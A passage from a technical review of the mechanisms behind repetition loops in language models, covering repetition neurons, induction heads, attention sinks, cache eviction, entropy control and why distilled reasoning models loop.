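where $a_n$ is its average activity over the 30 tokens before the onset and $\bar{a}_n$ its average over the 30 tokens after. Only a small number of neurons had high scores. The last layer held the most of them, and there was a second, smaller peak in the middle layers. In Gemma-2B, the activity of the top four kept climbing as the repetition went on.

A neuron could have a high score because it responds to repetition without causing it. So Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new repetitive texts per model and set the high-scoring neurons to zero from the point where repetition began. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was far more than switching off random neurons did. Perplexity changed little.

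They also tried the reverse on texts that hadn't repeated, adding 1 to each neuron's activity from the 51st token on. This made more texts repetitive than doing the same to random neurons, though that also caused a lot of repetition. In one example, about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to promote copying earlier text, not just words that are easy to repeat.

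Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem and do not explain the other 70%. The 30% is better read as the effect of one intervention than as a share of the cause. Later layers often compensate when a component stops working, so some of the loops that remained after the intervention may have depended on these neurons too. Other components could also start a loop on their own. The study didn't test whether the intervention impaired in-context learning.

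### Switching off heads and neurons together

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ran that test in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, mainly on LLaMA-3.1-8B. They found repetition neurons by the same method but chose induction heads differently from Wang and colleagues. They fed the model random sequences repeated four times and picked the heads that attended most to earlier copies of the next token. Wang and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the output, so the two methods may pick different heads.

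The model had to sort short sequences into two classes after seeing ten labelled examples. In one task, sequences like "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random letters had "Bar". Two other letter tasks used different patterns, and two word tasks used pairs such as a fruit followed by an animal. Doan and colleagues switched off either 250 repetition neurons in one part of the network or the top 31 induction heads, about 3% of the total. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Half the items in each task have the pattern, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two columns before it.

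| Task | Middle-layer neurons off: pattern items | Late-layer neurons off: pattern items | Heads off: pattern items | Heads off: other items | Heads off: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | −4 | −43 | −77 | +15 | −31 |
| Repeated last letter | −2 | −56 | −77 | +19 | −29 |
| Mirrored letters | −7 | −68 | −75 | +38 | −19 |
| Word pairs, first set | −2 | −38 | −53 | +3 | −25 |
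| Word pairs, second set | −5 | −59 | −63 | +18 | −22 |

Doan and colleagues describe the effect of removing the heads as a collapse of pattern recognition. Part of the effect is a shift towards the "Bar" answer, which lowers accuracy on one class and raises it somewhat on the other. But overall accuracy still falls by 19 to 31 points, a serious loss that confirms the heads are useful. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports a similar loss when training makes models rely less on induction heads. In two such models, accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% and 89% lower than in an ordinary model, and both did worse on almost all tasks that require taking an answer from the prompt.

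Switching off the late-layer neurons and the heads together reduced recognition of pattern items by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. Switching off equal numbers of random neurons and heads had almost no effect. Doan and colleagues infer a cascade, in which induction heads detect the repeated structure and activate repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. But in a simple chain, switching off either the heads or the neurons should do as much damage as switching off both. The extra damage from switching off both suggests that heads and neurons also contribute by separate routes, or that switching off only the top few left part of the chain working. To confirm the cascade, researchers would need to show that repetition neurons become less active when the induction heads are off.

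The locations of repetition neurons and induction heads offer only mixed support. Hiraoka and Inui found that the two peaked in some of the same layers in Gemma-2B but didn't line up well in Pythia and LLaMA. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that make models generate too much text, nevertheless attributes loops to coordinated circuits rather than one faulty component. The evidence that several components are involved is stronger than the evidence for a particular order among them.

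Doan and colleagues also tested 100 texts that LLaMA-3.1-8B had written with greedy decoding and that ended in repetition. The model had not been asked to copy anything, so this test comes close to the missing experiment on natural loops. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads when the repetition began sharply reduced the number of repetitive texts. Switching off random heads also reduced it, but by less, and switching off a larger share of the induction heads made repetition rise again. Induction heads therefore help sustain ordinary loops, but many other heads seem to contribute, which is consistent with the diffuse activity in Pythia. The renewed rise also suggests that damaging a network can itself cause loops.

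Late-layer repetition neurons cut repetition by up to 40%, but they're also the neurons that in-context learning needs. Doan and colleagues recommend the middle layers instead, where switching off 250 neurons reduced repetition and cost at most 7 points on pattern items. They checked this choice on two practical tasks:

- On film-review sentiment with five examples, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, went from 0.889 to 0.896 with the middle-layer neurons off and to 0.857 with the late-layer neurons off.
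- On translation into English, the middle-layer edit changed BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by less than 1 point. The late-layer edit lowered it by between 4 and 12 points.

Doan and colleagues add that the middle-layer edit reduced repetition in the translations, but the share of distinct word pairs fell very slightly, which is the opposite of what less repetition should produce. The edit looks cheap, then, but the evidence that it prevents loops comes from the 100 greedy texts. (Lazaridis and colleagues later tried editing as little as one neuron in Gemma 4.)

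### Features that induce repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a recognisable concept. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used existing SAEs to search for features that cause repetition in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

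They first gave each model texts full of repeated words, like "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack", and measured how much each layer favoured another "Jack" over a different word. Middle and final layers contributed most. Then, for each feature in the two most important layers, they added its direction to the model's activations during generation, a technique called steering, and scored the resulting answers. The score rises with the share of words that occur more than once. If the score reached 0.4, a threshold they set by reading sample texts, they called the feature a repetition feature.

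The next table gives their scores on questions that ask for lists. The middle columns show the effect of activating all the repetition features in a layer, or an equal number of other features.

| Model and layer | Unmodified | Other features on | Repetition features on | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
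| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The contrast between the middle columns comes partly from how Yao and colleagues chose the features. They selected repetition features because activating them caused repetition, and the other features had failed the same test. Switching features off is more informative because the selection did not depend on its effect. It clearly helped GPT2-small and Llama with lists, but made almost no difference on ordinary factual questions, where the unmodified models scored only 0.15 to 0.20.

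The features' labels raise another doubt. The features that turned up on more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, times and mathematics, and none of the published labels describes repetition itself. If a feature pushes a model strongly towards names, the model may simply keep writing names. Such a feature could cause a fixation on a type of content without being part of a general copying mechanism, and the score can't distinguish the two because it counts repeated single words.

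Yao and colleagues found little harm from switching the features off. They turned features down to a small positive value (0.01), because earlier work had used negative values to make models forget knowledge. In small case studies, Llama-3.1-8B still correctly answered questions about Rome and the Vatican after they turned off features related to those words. But those questions test what the model learned in training. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still copy from examples in the prompt, the ability that suffered most when Doan and colleagues switched off induction heads.

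## Attention concentration, falling entropy and shrinking internal variety

While a model loops, changes appear across the whole network as well as in the heads and neurons that copy text. Attention concentrates on the repeated text, next-token probability concentrates on one token, and activations become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. These changes accompany loops so regularly that researchers have proposed each of them as what sustains a loop. However, most of the evidence is observational, and the few experiments that deliberately changed one of these quantities suggest a more complicated relationship.

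### Attention at both ends of the context

In reasoning models, attention falls mainly on the attention sinks at the start of the context and on the latest tokens, so a plot of the weights by position looks like a V. Duan and colleagues found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, counting the last 128 tokens as recent. The weights in each head must add up to 1, and a sink absorbs whatever weight isn't useful elsewhere.

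A bias toward recent text is harmless while that text is varied. But once a model has written the same 25-token sentence six times, the last 128 tokens contain nothing else. Duan and colleagues argue that this drives self-reinforcement, because the model then attends mostly to its own repetitions. They also saw attention rise on copies that had already left the 128-token window, so the bias toward recent text can't be the only cause of the build-up.

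They then used cosine similarity to compare the model's activations at the same token in successive cycles, such as the "But" that opened each round of a repeated argument. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a loop, it rose quickly to nearly 1 in every layer, and the difference in the vectors' lengths vanished. Nearly identical activations give nearly identical predictions, so by that stage each cycle is about as likely to continue as the one before.

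The activations still reflect that the model is looping. In Qwen3-8B and the other model that Duan and colleagues studied closely, simple classifiers told looping activations from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy, but the models kept looping.

All of this evidence is correlational. A network processing the same text again will produce similar activations whether or not attention sustains the loop, and Duan and colleagues did not alter the attention weights to see whether a loop would end. Attention also doesn't always settle on recent text. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a failed chapter in which attention began alternating between the current chapter and material outside it when the repetition set in. This is only one example, but it suggests that attention can move during a loop as long as its pattern recurs.

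### High attention without a loop

After reading one word a thousand times, some models drift into unrelated text instead of repeating the word, which suggests that attention to repeated text is not enough to sustain a loop. In one example from Yona and colleagues, LLaMA-1 went from a long run of "poem" to an account of social change in the nineteenth-century United States, and then got stuck repeating a few sentences of that account.

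They traced the drift to the mechanism that creates attention sinks. In LLaMA-2 it works like this:

1. The heads in the first attention layer prefer to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token in a text has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, and this gives it a distinctive activation.
2. In an early layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to that activation and add very large values to the first token's residual stream.
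3. Later layers give the position a great deal of attention, whatever the token means.

In a long run of one word, a head can attend to almost nothing but copies of that word, so the result is much the same as if each copy attended only to itself, as the first word of a text does. The first layer therefore processes each copy like the start of a text, and the sink neurons turn the copies into false sinks.

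Yona and colleagues also proved a general version. When $n$ copies of one token follow a prompt of $k$ tokens, the prompt's share of a head's attention shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $k/n$. If every token had equal weight, a 100-token prompt would hold 50% of the attention after 100 copies and 9% after 1,000. As $n$ grows, the activation at the last copy approaches the activation that token would have on its own. This gives one reason activations converge during repetition, at least when the repeated unit is a single token.

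The number of copies needed to produce false sinks varied widely between models:

| Model | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

Interventions on the sink neurons provide causal evidence. Setting these neurons to zero shrank the abnormally large activations at both the first token and the repeated ones. In the researchers' example, when they held a sink neuron at its ordinary value everywhere except the first position, the model kept repeating the word as instructed. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by less than 2 points. The account doesn't cover every case, because some words, such as "dust", never became sinks in LLaMA-2, and the other models' first layers behave somewhat differently.

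A typical tight loop is unlikely to end this way, because it repeats a phrase of several different tokens rather than a single token, and it usually reaches the length limit before the thousandth copy. The result is more useful for interpreting attention weights. A false sink receives heavy attention but does little to promote another copy, so a rise in attention to repeated text doesn't show that the text has gained influence over the next token.

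### When the cache discards text

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, looked at individual heads during loops and found that some of them lock onto a narrow suffix, meaning the last stretch of the text. They explain why the lock can hold with a property of rotary position embeddings, the method many current models use to represent word order. Under this method, the score $s_{t,i}$ between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $i$ depends on the two vectors and on the distance $t-i$, but not on where in the text they stand. Suppose the text repeats every $P$ tokens, so that queries and keys do too. The distance between $t-P$ and $i-P$ is the same as between $t$ and $i$, which gives

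$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

Each head therefore reads the same relative positions in every cycle. The argument shows that a loop is self-consistent once it has formed. Xu, Wu and colleagues assume that queries and keys are already periodic, so they don't explain how the periodicity arises. Their conclusion that a loop also recovers from small disturbances depends on a further assumption, which they don't test, that such disturbances shrink from step to step.

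They also suspected that memory-saving measures make loops worse. To limit the size of the KV cache, programs often discard part of it. One popular policy, H2O, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention in total since they entered the cache:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{t'=i}^{t} \alpha_i^{(t')}$$

where $\alpha_i^{(t')}$ is the attention that token $i$ received at step $t'$. In a loop, the copies attract attention and collect high scores. H2O would then keep the copies and throw away the varied text that might have led the model elsewhere.

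To test this, Xu, Wu and colleagues gave two small models long stories with instructions to repeatedly draft, correct and expand a text. They used greedy decoding and capped the cache at 1,024 tokens.

| Cache policy | What it keeps | Loops, Qwen3-1.7B | Loops, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | Everything | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| StreamingLLM | The first and latest tokens | 97.2% | 98.4% |
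| H2O | The most attended tokens | 99.8% | 100% |

The order is as predicted, and H2O's outputs were also the most repetitive by two other measures. But the models looped almost every time with the full cache, so discarding text can't have started most of these loops. More than half of the increase also occurred with StreamingLLM, which ignores attention scores. Choosing tokens by attention added only 2.6 points in one model and 1.6 in the other. On a second set of prompts, which asked for structured data, the models looped every time under all three policies, so those results couldn't show any amplification.

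Losing the instructions could explain part of the increase without any feedback through attention. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, tested cache policies on reasoning tasks and found that keeping the prompt matters most. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B got 45.9% right with a policy that discarded tokens at random and 87.4% with one that discarded at random but always kept the prompt. The second policy also beat every policy that ranked tokens by attention. The study measured accuracy, not looping. Still, the prompts in the LoopGuard test were long documents that probably didn't fit in 1,024 tokens, and a model that has lost its instructions has less context to steer it away from repetition.

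Kolawole and Smith (2026) give stronger evidence in *EpiKV* that discarding text can cause loops. They ran two reasoning models on the same mathematics problems with and without a capped cache and sorted the errors into wrong answers and runs that never stopped. Under the best policies, the runs that finished were wrong about as often as with a full cache, and nearly all the additional errors came from runs that looped until the length limit. In one of these runs, the model reached the right answer, restated it hundreds of times and then wrote the digit 2 until it ran out of tokens.

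Their findings also qualify the suspicion about attention. The policy that reduced looping ranks tokens by how strongly the model's last eight queries attend to them, while filling spare space according to a score fixed when each token first appeared made more runs loop. With a cache of only 512 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model had the following accuracy:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 69.9% |
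| EpiKV, which uses the last eight queries | 66.5% |
| RaaS, which keeps the most recently attended tokens | 64.8% |
| EpiKV without the recent queries | 57.8% |
| H2O | 56.6% |

The two policies that follow the model's current attention did far better than the one that sums attention over the whole run. This could be consistent with LoopGuard, because recent attention may pick out useful context while the model is still reasoning but pick out the repeated copies once it has begun to loop. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Xu, Wu and colleagues did show that deleting the repeated tail from the cache after a loop had formed cut the loop rate to below 3%, which is good causal evidence that the stored copies help to sustain the loop.

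### Holding entropy constant

According to the toxicity account of induction heads, falling entropy helps keep a loop going. If the fall in entropy were what drives the loop, preventing the fall should prevent the loop.

*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to control uncertainty. The surprise of a token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The method compares each chosen token's surprise with a target, then widens or narrows the set of candidates for the next token to keep the average on target. In tests on the smallest GPT-2, texts with the same average surprise contained about the same amount of repetition, whether they were produced by Mirostat or by one of several ordinary sampling methods. Repetition of long sequences almost disappeared above roughly 2.5 bits per token, but it remained at lower targets even though Mirostat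 was holding surprise steady.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) ran a more direct test in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*. They had Qwen3-4B-Base continue an encyclopedia article about the philosopher Martin Heidegger. At every step they adjusted the temperature to hold the entropy of the next-token distribution at a fixed value, raising the temperature if the model became more certain. The model still collapsed when the fixed value was too low. At 1 nat, the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, only about 5% of the continuations kept their variety for 1,000 tokens.

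At 2 nats of entropy, equivalent to about seven equally likely tokens, verbatim loops were less common, but the text often became repetitive in subtler ways. One example repeated the phrase "is a fundamental aspect of Dasein's being" (Dasein is Heidegger's term for human existence) with different subjects, such as historicity and temporality. Another was a semantic loop that kept returning to the phrase "Being-in-the-world" without developing it.

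Collapse therefore does not require a steady fall in entropy. The level of entropy does matter, since the rate of looping changed when Du and Tanaka-Ishii set that level themselves. Low entropy is therefore a cause of looping, but something else must explain why a model's variety keeps shrinking even when it is equally uncertain at every step.

The test is slightly weaker because the researchers computed the entropy over the 50 most likely tokens but also applied top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.85 and the other 49 share the rest equally. The entropy is 1 nat, as required. If the top-p filter is applied afterwards, it drops most of the 49 and leaves only about 0.38 nats. The entropy of the distribution actually sampled could therefore have fallen during a loop while the controlled value stayed the same. This is an extreme case, and the filter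 would usually matter less at 2 nats, where softer collapse still occurred.

### Measuring variety with the correlation dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii propose that a looping model loses variety in its states over time, which the uncertainty at any single step doesn't capture. They represent the state at step $t$ by a vector $x_t$ that holds the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary. As the model writes, these vectors trace a path through a space with many thousands of dimensions. The correlation sum measures how often the path returns close to somewhere it has already been:

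$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{t(t-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left(\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert < \varepsilon\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two points are closer than $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so $C(\varepsilon)$ is the share of all pairs that are closer than $\varepsilon$. If $C(\varepsilon)$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^d$, the exponent $d$ is the correlation dimension. In practice, $d$ is the slope of $\log C$ against $\log \varepsilon$ over a chosen range of $\varepsilon$.

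Doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of close pairs when points are scattered along a line, so $d=1$, and quadruples it when they are scattered over a flat sheet, so $d=2$. In a perfect ten-token loop, the path visits only ten points, so about a tenth of all pairs coincide exactly. Increasing $\varepsilon$ slightly adds no more close pairs, so $d=0$.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025) found in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* that well-trained models give a correlation dimension of around 6.5 for articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At that value, doubling the distance threshold $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of close pairs by about 90. Plainly repetitive text scored 1.83, and randomly shuffled words scored above 10. They interpret two nearby points as a sign that a writer could leave out the text between them without much effect on what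 follows. In a loop, a reader could skip whole cycles.

They also had GPT-4o write normal and deliberately poor answers to twenty questions, and compared the dimension with perplexity.

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

The dimension falls for repetitive, bland and incoherent answers, whereas perplexity falls for the first two but rises for incoherent ones. A low dimension can therefore signal any of the three problems, but it is a poor guide to which one is present, since repetitive and incoherent answers score almost the same.

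The 2026 experiments tracked the dimension during generation. In one run that collapsed, the dimension stayed stable through the ordinary text and then dropped sharply. Entropy fluctuated long before the loop, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell only once verbatim repetition was obvious. Across many runs, the dimension and the rate of exact looping changed together as Du and Tanaka-Ishii varied the temperature or the entropy target. They counted a continuation as collapsed if its dimension fell to 8 or below. That threshold isn't comparable with the earlier 6.5, because the two papers measure the slope over different ranges of $\varepsilon$.

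A low dimension describes the collapse more completely than entropy does, and may appear earlier, but it can't by itself show what causes a loop. The dimension is computed from the model's own predictions, and a model that repeats its predictions must revisit the same points.

### A small model of the feedback

To show how variety could disappear even though the temperature never changes, Du and Tanaka-Ishii built a model with no language in it. A point moves around a plane. At each step the program picks one of several rules at random, and half the rules pull the point to the left while the other half pull it to the right. The choice depends on the average horizontal position so far:

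$$m_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s, \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2m_t/\beta}}$$

Here $\beta$ acts as the temperature. If the point has by chance spent more time on the right, $m_t$ is positive and the next rule is more likely to pull the point right again.

A simplified version shows where the critical temperature comes from. Let each position be either +1 or −1, so that the expected next position is $\tanh(m_t/\beta)$. Suppose the running average reaches 0.2 by chance. At $\beta=2$ the expected next position is 0.10, which is below the average, so the average drifts back towards zero. At $\beta=0.5$ it is 0.38, which is above the average, so the average grows until it settles at about 0.96, where 98% of positions are +1. The critical temperature is $\beta=1$. Early chance steps determine where the point stays when $\beta$ is below 1, but their effect fades when it is above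 1.

The full model behaves the same way. Above its critical temperature, the path explores the whole available region, and below it, the path stays trapped on one side. Shrinking the running average by 0.01% at every step freed the path with no increase in temperature. In this model, the accumulated bias traps the point, and a low temperature only lets that bias grow.

A transformer, however, doesn't keep a running average of its past states. Its attention heads weight earlier tokens very unequally, and it can get stuck in far more than two places. The small model's rules also always pull nearby points closer together, which Du and Tanaka-Ishii acknowledge is not strictly true of language models. They present the small model as an illustration of one shared feature, that past states influence the next step. It doesn't predict the temperature at which a given language model will begin to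 loop, or establish that language models have a sharp critical temperature. Qwen3-4B-Base went from mostly collapsing to mostly not collapsing somewhat above a temperature of 0.7, but a gradual change could look similar in a limited number of runs.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii provide better evidence by measuring, in the language model itself, how strongly different directions in the stored values persist from one token to the next, on a scale where 1 means complete persistence. In ordinary text, the most persistent direction was already close to 1 in most layers, and others were typically between 0.5 and 0.8. When a run collapsed, the second most persistent direction dropped towards 0 in some layers, leaving a single dominant direction.

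That observation is also correlational, but they then weakened the most persistent directions during generation. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of runs that avoided collapse from 8% to 56%. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen directions by the same amount helped much less, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the cache in general. Persistent directions appear to help sustain collapse in this model, although 44% of the runs still collapsed.

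Feedback can also produce repetition in models that don't write one token after another. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many steps. In *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one such model repeated itself more when each step's draft fed more strongly into the next. A model trained without that feedback hardly repeated itself.

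## Why reasoning models loop

Feedback explains why a loop continues once the context holds several copies of a sentence, but not why a reasoning model writes the first few copies or why one model does this much more often than another. Pipis and colleagues attribute the start of loops to errors in learning, which are differences between the model's learned probabilities and those in its training text. Duan and colleagues look at the tasks and phrases that come just before a loop. The two groups disagree about whether larger models loop less.

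### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. The table shows how often two groups of models looped with greedy decoding.

| Models | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
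|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, with its teacher QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning they were trained on a larger model's outputs. If the 1.5B student had learned the probabilities of its teacher, QwQ-32B, exactly, it would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does, so it must have learned some of them wrongly. The errors may be small, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and a small error can change which token that is.

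Models also looped more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each 15-problem exam by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then took the five easiest and the five hardest. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of its responses to the easy problems and 51% to the hard ones. Looping is uncommon at 0.8, so the hard problems probably weren't ranked as hard just because the model looped on them.

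Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped in 43% and 45% of responses, were the exception because they looped more on easy problems. They often found and presented the answer, then wrote sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. A model that solves more problems reaches this point more often, so some loops happen because the model doesn't stop after answering, not because it is stuck on the problem.

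*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports a similar connection between difficulty and wasted text in Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model. On hard problems, the model's responses fell into two groups. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, and those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. Some of the long responses may not have looped, but the model rarely recovered if it hadn't found the answer early.

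### When the right step is hard to recognise

Pipis and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, the teacher's text reaches a point in a proof where it either moves forward, with probability $1-p$, or restates something already established, with probability $p$. Restating is easy to learn because it works in much the same way in every proof. Moving forward depends on the problem, and a small model may be unable to identify the right step among $n$ plausible ones.

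To see what such a model learns, suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of problem, each with its own right step, and the model can't tell the kinds apart. It then has to use the same probabilities for all of them: $q_0$ for going back and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for the forward steps. Its average training loss is

$$\ell = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when the forward steps share their probability equally, so each gets $(1-q_0)/n$. The only unknown left is $q_0$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

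$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{1-p}{1-q_0}, \quad \text{so} \quad q_0 = p$$

The model learns the correct probability for going back, but gives the right forward step only $(1-p)/n$.

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each forward step has 0.14. Under the teacher's probabilities, greedy decoding would move forward, since 0.7 is more than 0.3. Under the student's, it goes back. If the probabilities are the same when the model returns to this point, it goes back again. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. It begins when

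$$\frac{1-p}{n} < p, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p = 0.3$ the threshold is 2.33. With two candidates, each forward step has a probability of 0.35, so greedy decoding still moves on, although it picks the wrong step half the time. With three, each has a probability of 0.23 and the loop begins. The threshold is higher if the teacher goes back less often. $n$ must exceed 9 when $p = 0.1$ and 99 when $p = 0.01$. Many instruction-tuned models loop less than reasoning models from the same family, possibly because their training text contains less backtracking.

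The calculation treats a step as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Pipis and colleagues point out that a step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the whole step is still $n$ times less likely. Greedy decoding, however, compares single tokens rather than whole steps. If all five forward steps began with "Next", that word would have a probability of 0.7. The model would then move forward, perhaps making a mistake, instead of looping. The mechanism works best when the candidate steps differ from the first token onward.

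The letter-pairing problem provides some evidence from a real model. Pipis and colleagues cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer just as its final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue it. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for useful insights. One insight is that if the last word contains G, no pair can consist of two letters that come after G. GPT-5 found an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. The student gave useful steps too little probability, as the mechanism requires, but the results don't show that it spread the remaining probability over steps it couldn't tell apart.

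### A graph with one hard step

Pipis and colleagues tested the mechanism by training small transformers on walks through a star-shaped graph, where they knew the correct probabilities. A start node leads to a central root, and five separate paths run outwards from it, one of which ends at the goal. The model reads a list of the graph's connections, along with the start and the goal, and then writes the walk node by node. Every example uses new labels for the nodes, so memorising a route doesn't help.

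At each node, the training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Most moves are easy to learn because every node except the root has only one way forward. At the root, the model has to work out which of the five paths ends at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed in 2024 that ordinary next-token training fails to teach models this choice.

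With greedy decoding, a transformer with 85 million parameters often went back and forth between the start and the root, as the calculation predicts. It reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, while choosing a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. On a graph with shorter paths, where the right one is easier to find, the same kind of model almost always reached the goal and didn't loop. The training walks jumped back equally often in both cases, so the difference comes from how hard the forward step was to learn. This is stronger evidence than the AIME comparison, because hard competition problems differ from easy ones in many ways besides difficulty.

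Pipis and colleagues then used the shorter paths to test the effect of model size. With greedy decoding, a 12-layer model never jumped back from the root, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. Because all three learned from the same kind of data, this is good evidence that limited capacity can cause loops by itself.

The small models also made an error that the calculation doesn't predict. They should have learned a probability of 0.3 for jumping back, but at the root they gave it 0.47 on average with two layers and 0.75 with one. Walks with many returns count more heavily in these averages. Counting each walk equally gives 0.36 and 0.53, which is still too high. Small models may therefore loop partly because they overestimate the easy step. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers fixed a training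 error and retrained the graph models.)

Liquid AI also lists overestimated tokens as a cause of loops. It says a model that has learned a token like "Wait" too strongly tends to write it when uncertain. An early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B looped in 10.2% of answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts.

### Returning to the same mistake

The second mechanism can produce loops even when no step is hard to learn. In another training set, each walk picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and returns to the start if it hasn't reached the goal. The correct probability for each path is therefore 0.2. If a model made small errors at the start that were unrelated from one visit to the next, it would try different paths and soon find the goal.

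The trained model's errors were small, but they tended to favour the same path each time. With greedy decoding, it took its most frequent path about 12 times per walk and found the goal in 44% of tests. Pipis and colleagues also tracked the second most likely path, which greedy decoding doesn't choose, to test whether the model preferred certain paths only because its earlier choices were in the context. The second choice stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, far more than chance, so those earlier choices can't fully explain the model's preferences.

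A small change to the training walks removed the loops. Once a walk had taken a path, the researchers lowered that path's probability by 0.1 on later visits and split the 0.1 evenly among the untried paths. After one failed attempt, the tried path had a probability of 0.1 and each of the others had 0.225. This gap was larger than the model's typical errors, so greedy decoding always chose a new path and reached the goal in every test.

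When both mechanisms act together, a path that has just failed can become the likeliest one. Pipis and colleagues showed this with a graph of ten paths, where the teacher takes the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. They suggest the following explanation:

1. At first, the student can't tell the paths apart, and it tries a wrong one.
2. That path now stands out because the context shows where it led, so the student can learn its probability of 0.125.
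3. The student still can't distinguish the other nine paths. It spreads the remaining 0.875 over them, which gives each about 0.097.
4. Greedy decoding picks the failed path again because 0.125 is more than 0.097.

In the experiment, the student took its most frequent path about 17 times per walk and reached the goal in only 15% of tests.

The trace about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 shows a similar pattern. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the digits in the even positions must add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which isn't one of the available digits. The model wrote that this couldn't be right, started again and made the same mistake about five more times. Pipis and colleagues then sampled 50 new continuations per model from the first contradiction,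 at a temperature of 0.7. QwQ-32B escaped in all 50, and its student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, escaped in 19.

Rejecting a result doesn't help much if the model fails to find the step that caused it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which a model repeatedly attempts a problem with $n$ steps. After each failure, the model marks one step as wrong, which lowers that step's logit by a fixed amount. If it marks the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only moderately with $n$. But if it marks only steps in the second half, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts, which is 1,024 attempts for a 20-step problem. The student in the eight-digit trace similarly found the contradiction but not the assumption behind it.

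Self-reinforcement makes a step more likely each time it appears, so a reasoning trace that repeats a step in order to reject it could make that step either more or less likely. The analysis of repeated attempts assumes that rejecting a step makes it less likely overall, which is evidently not always true of real models.

### Numerical loops and statement loops

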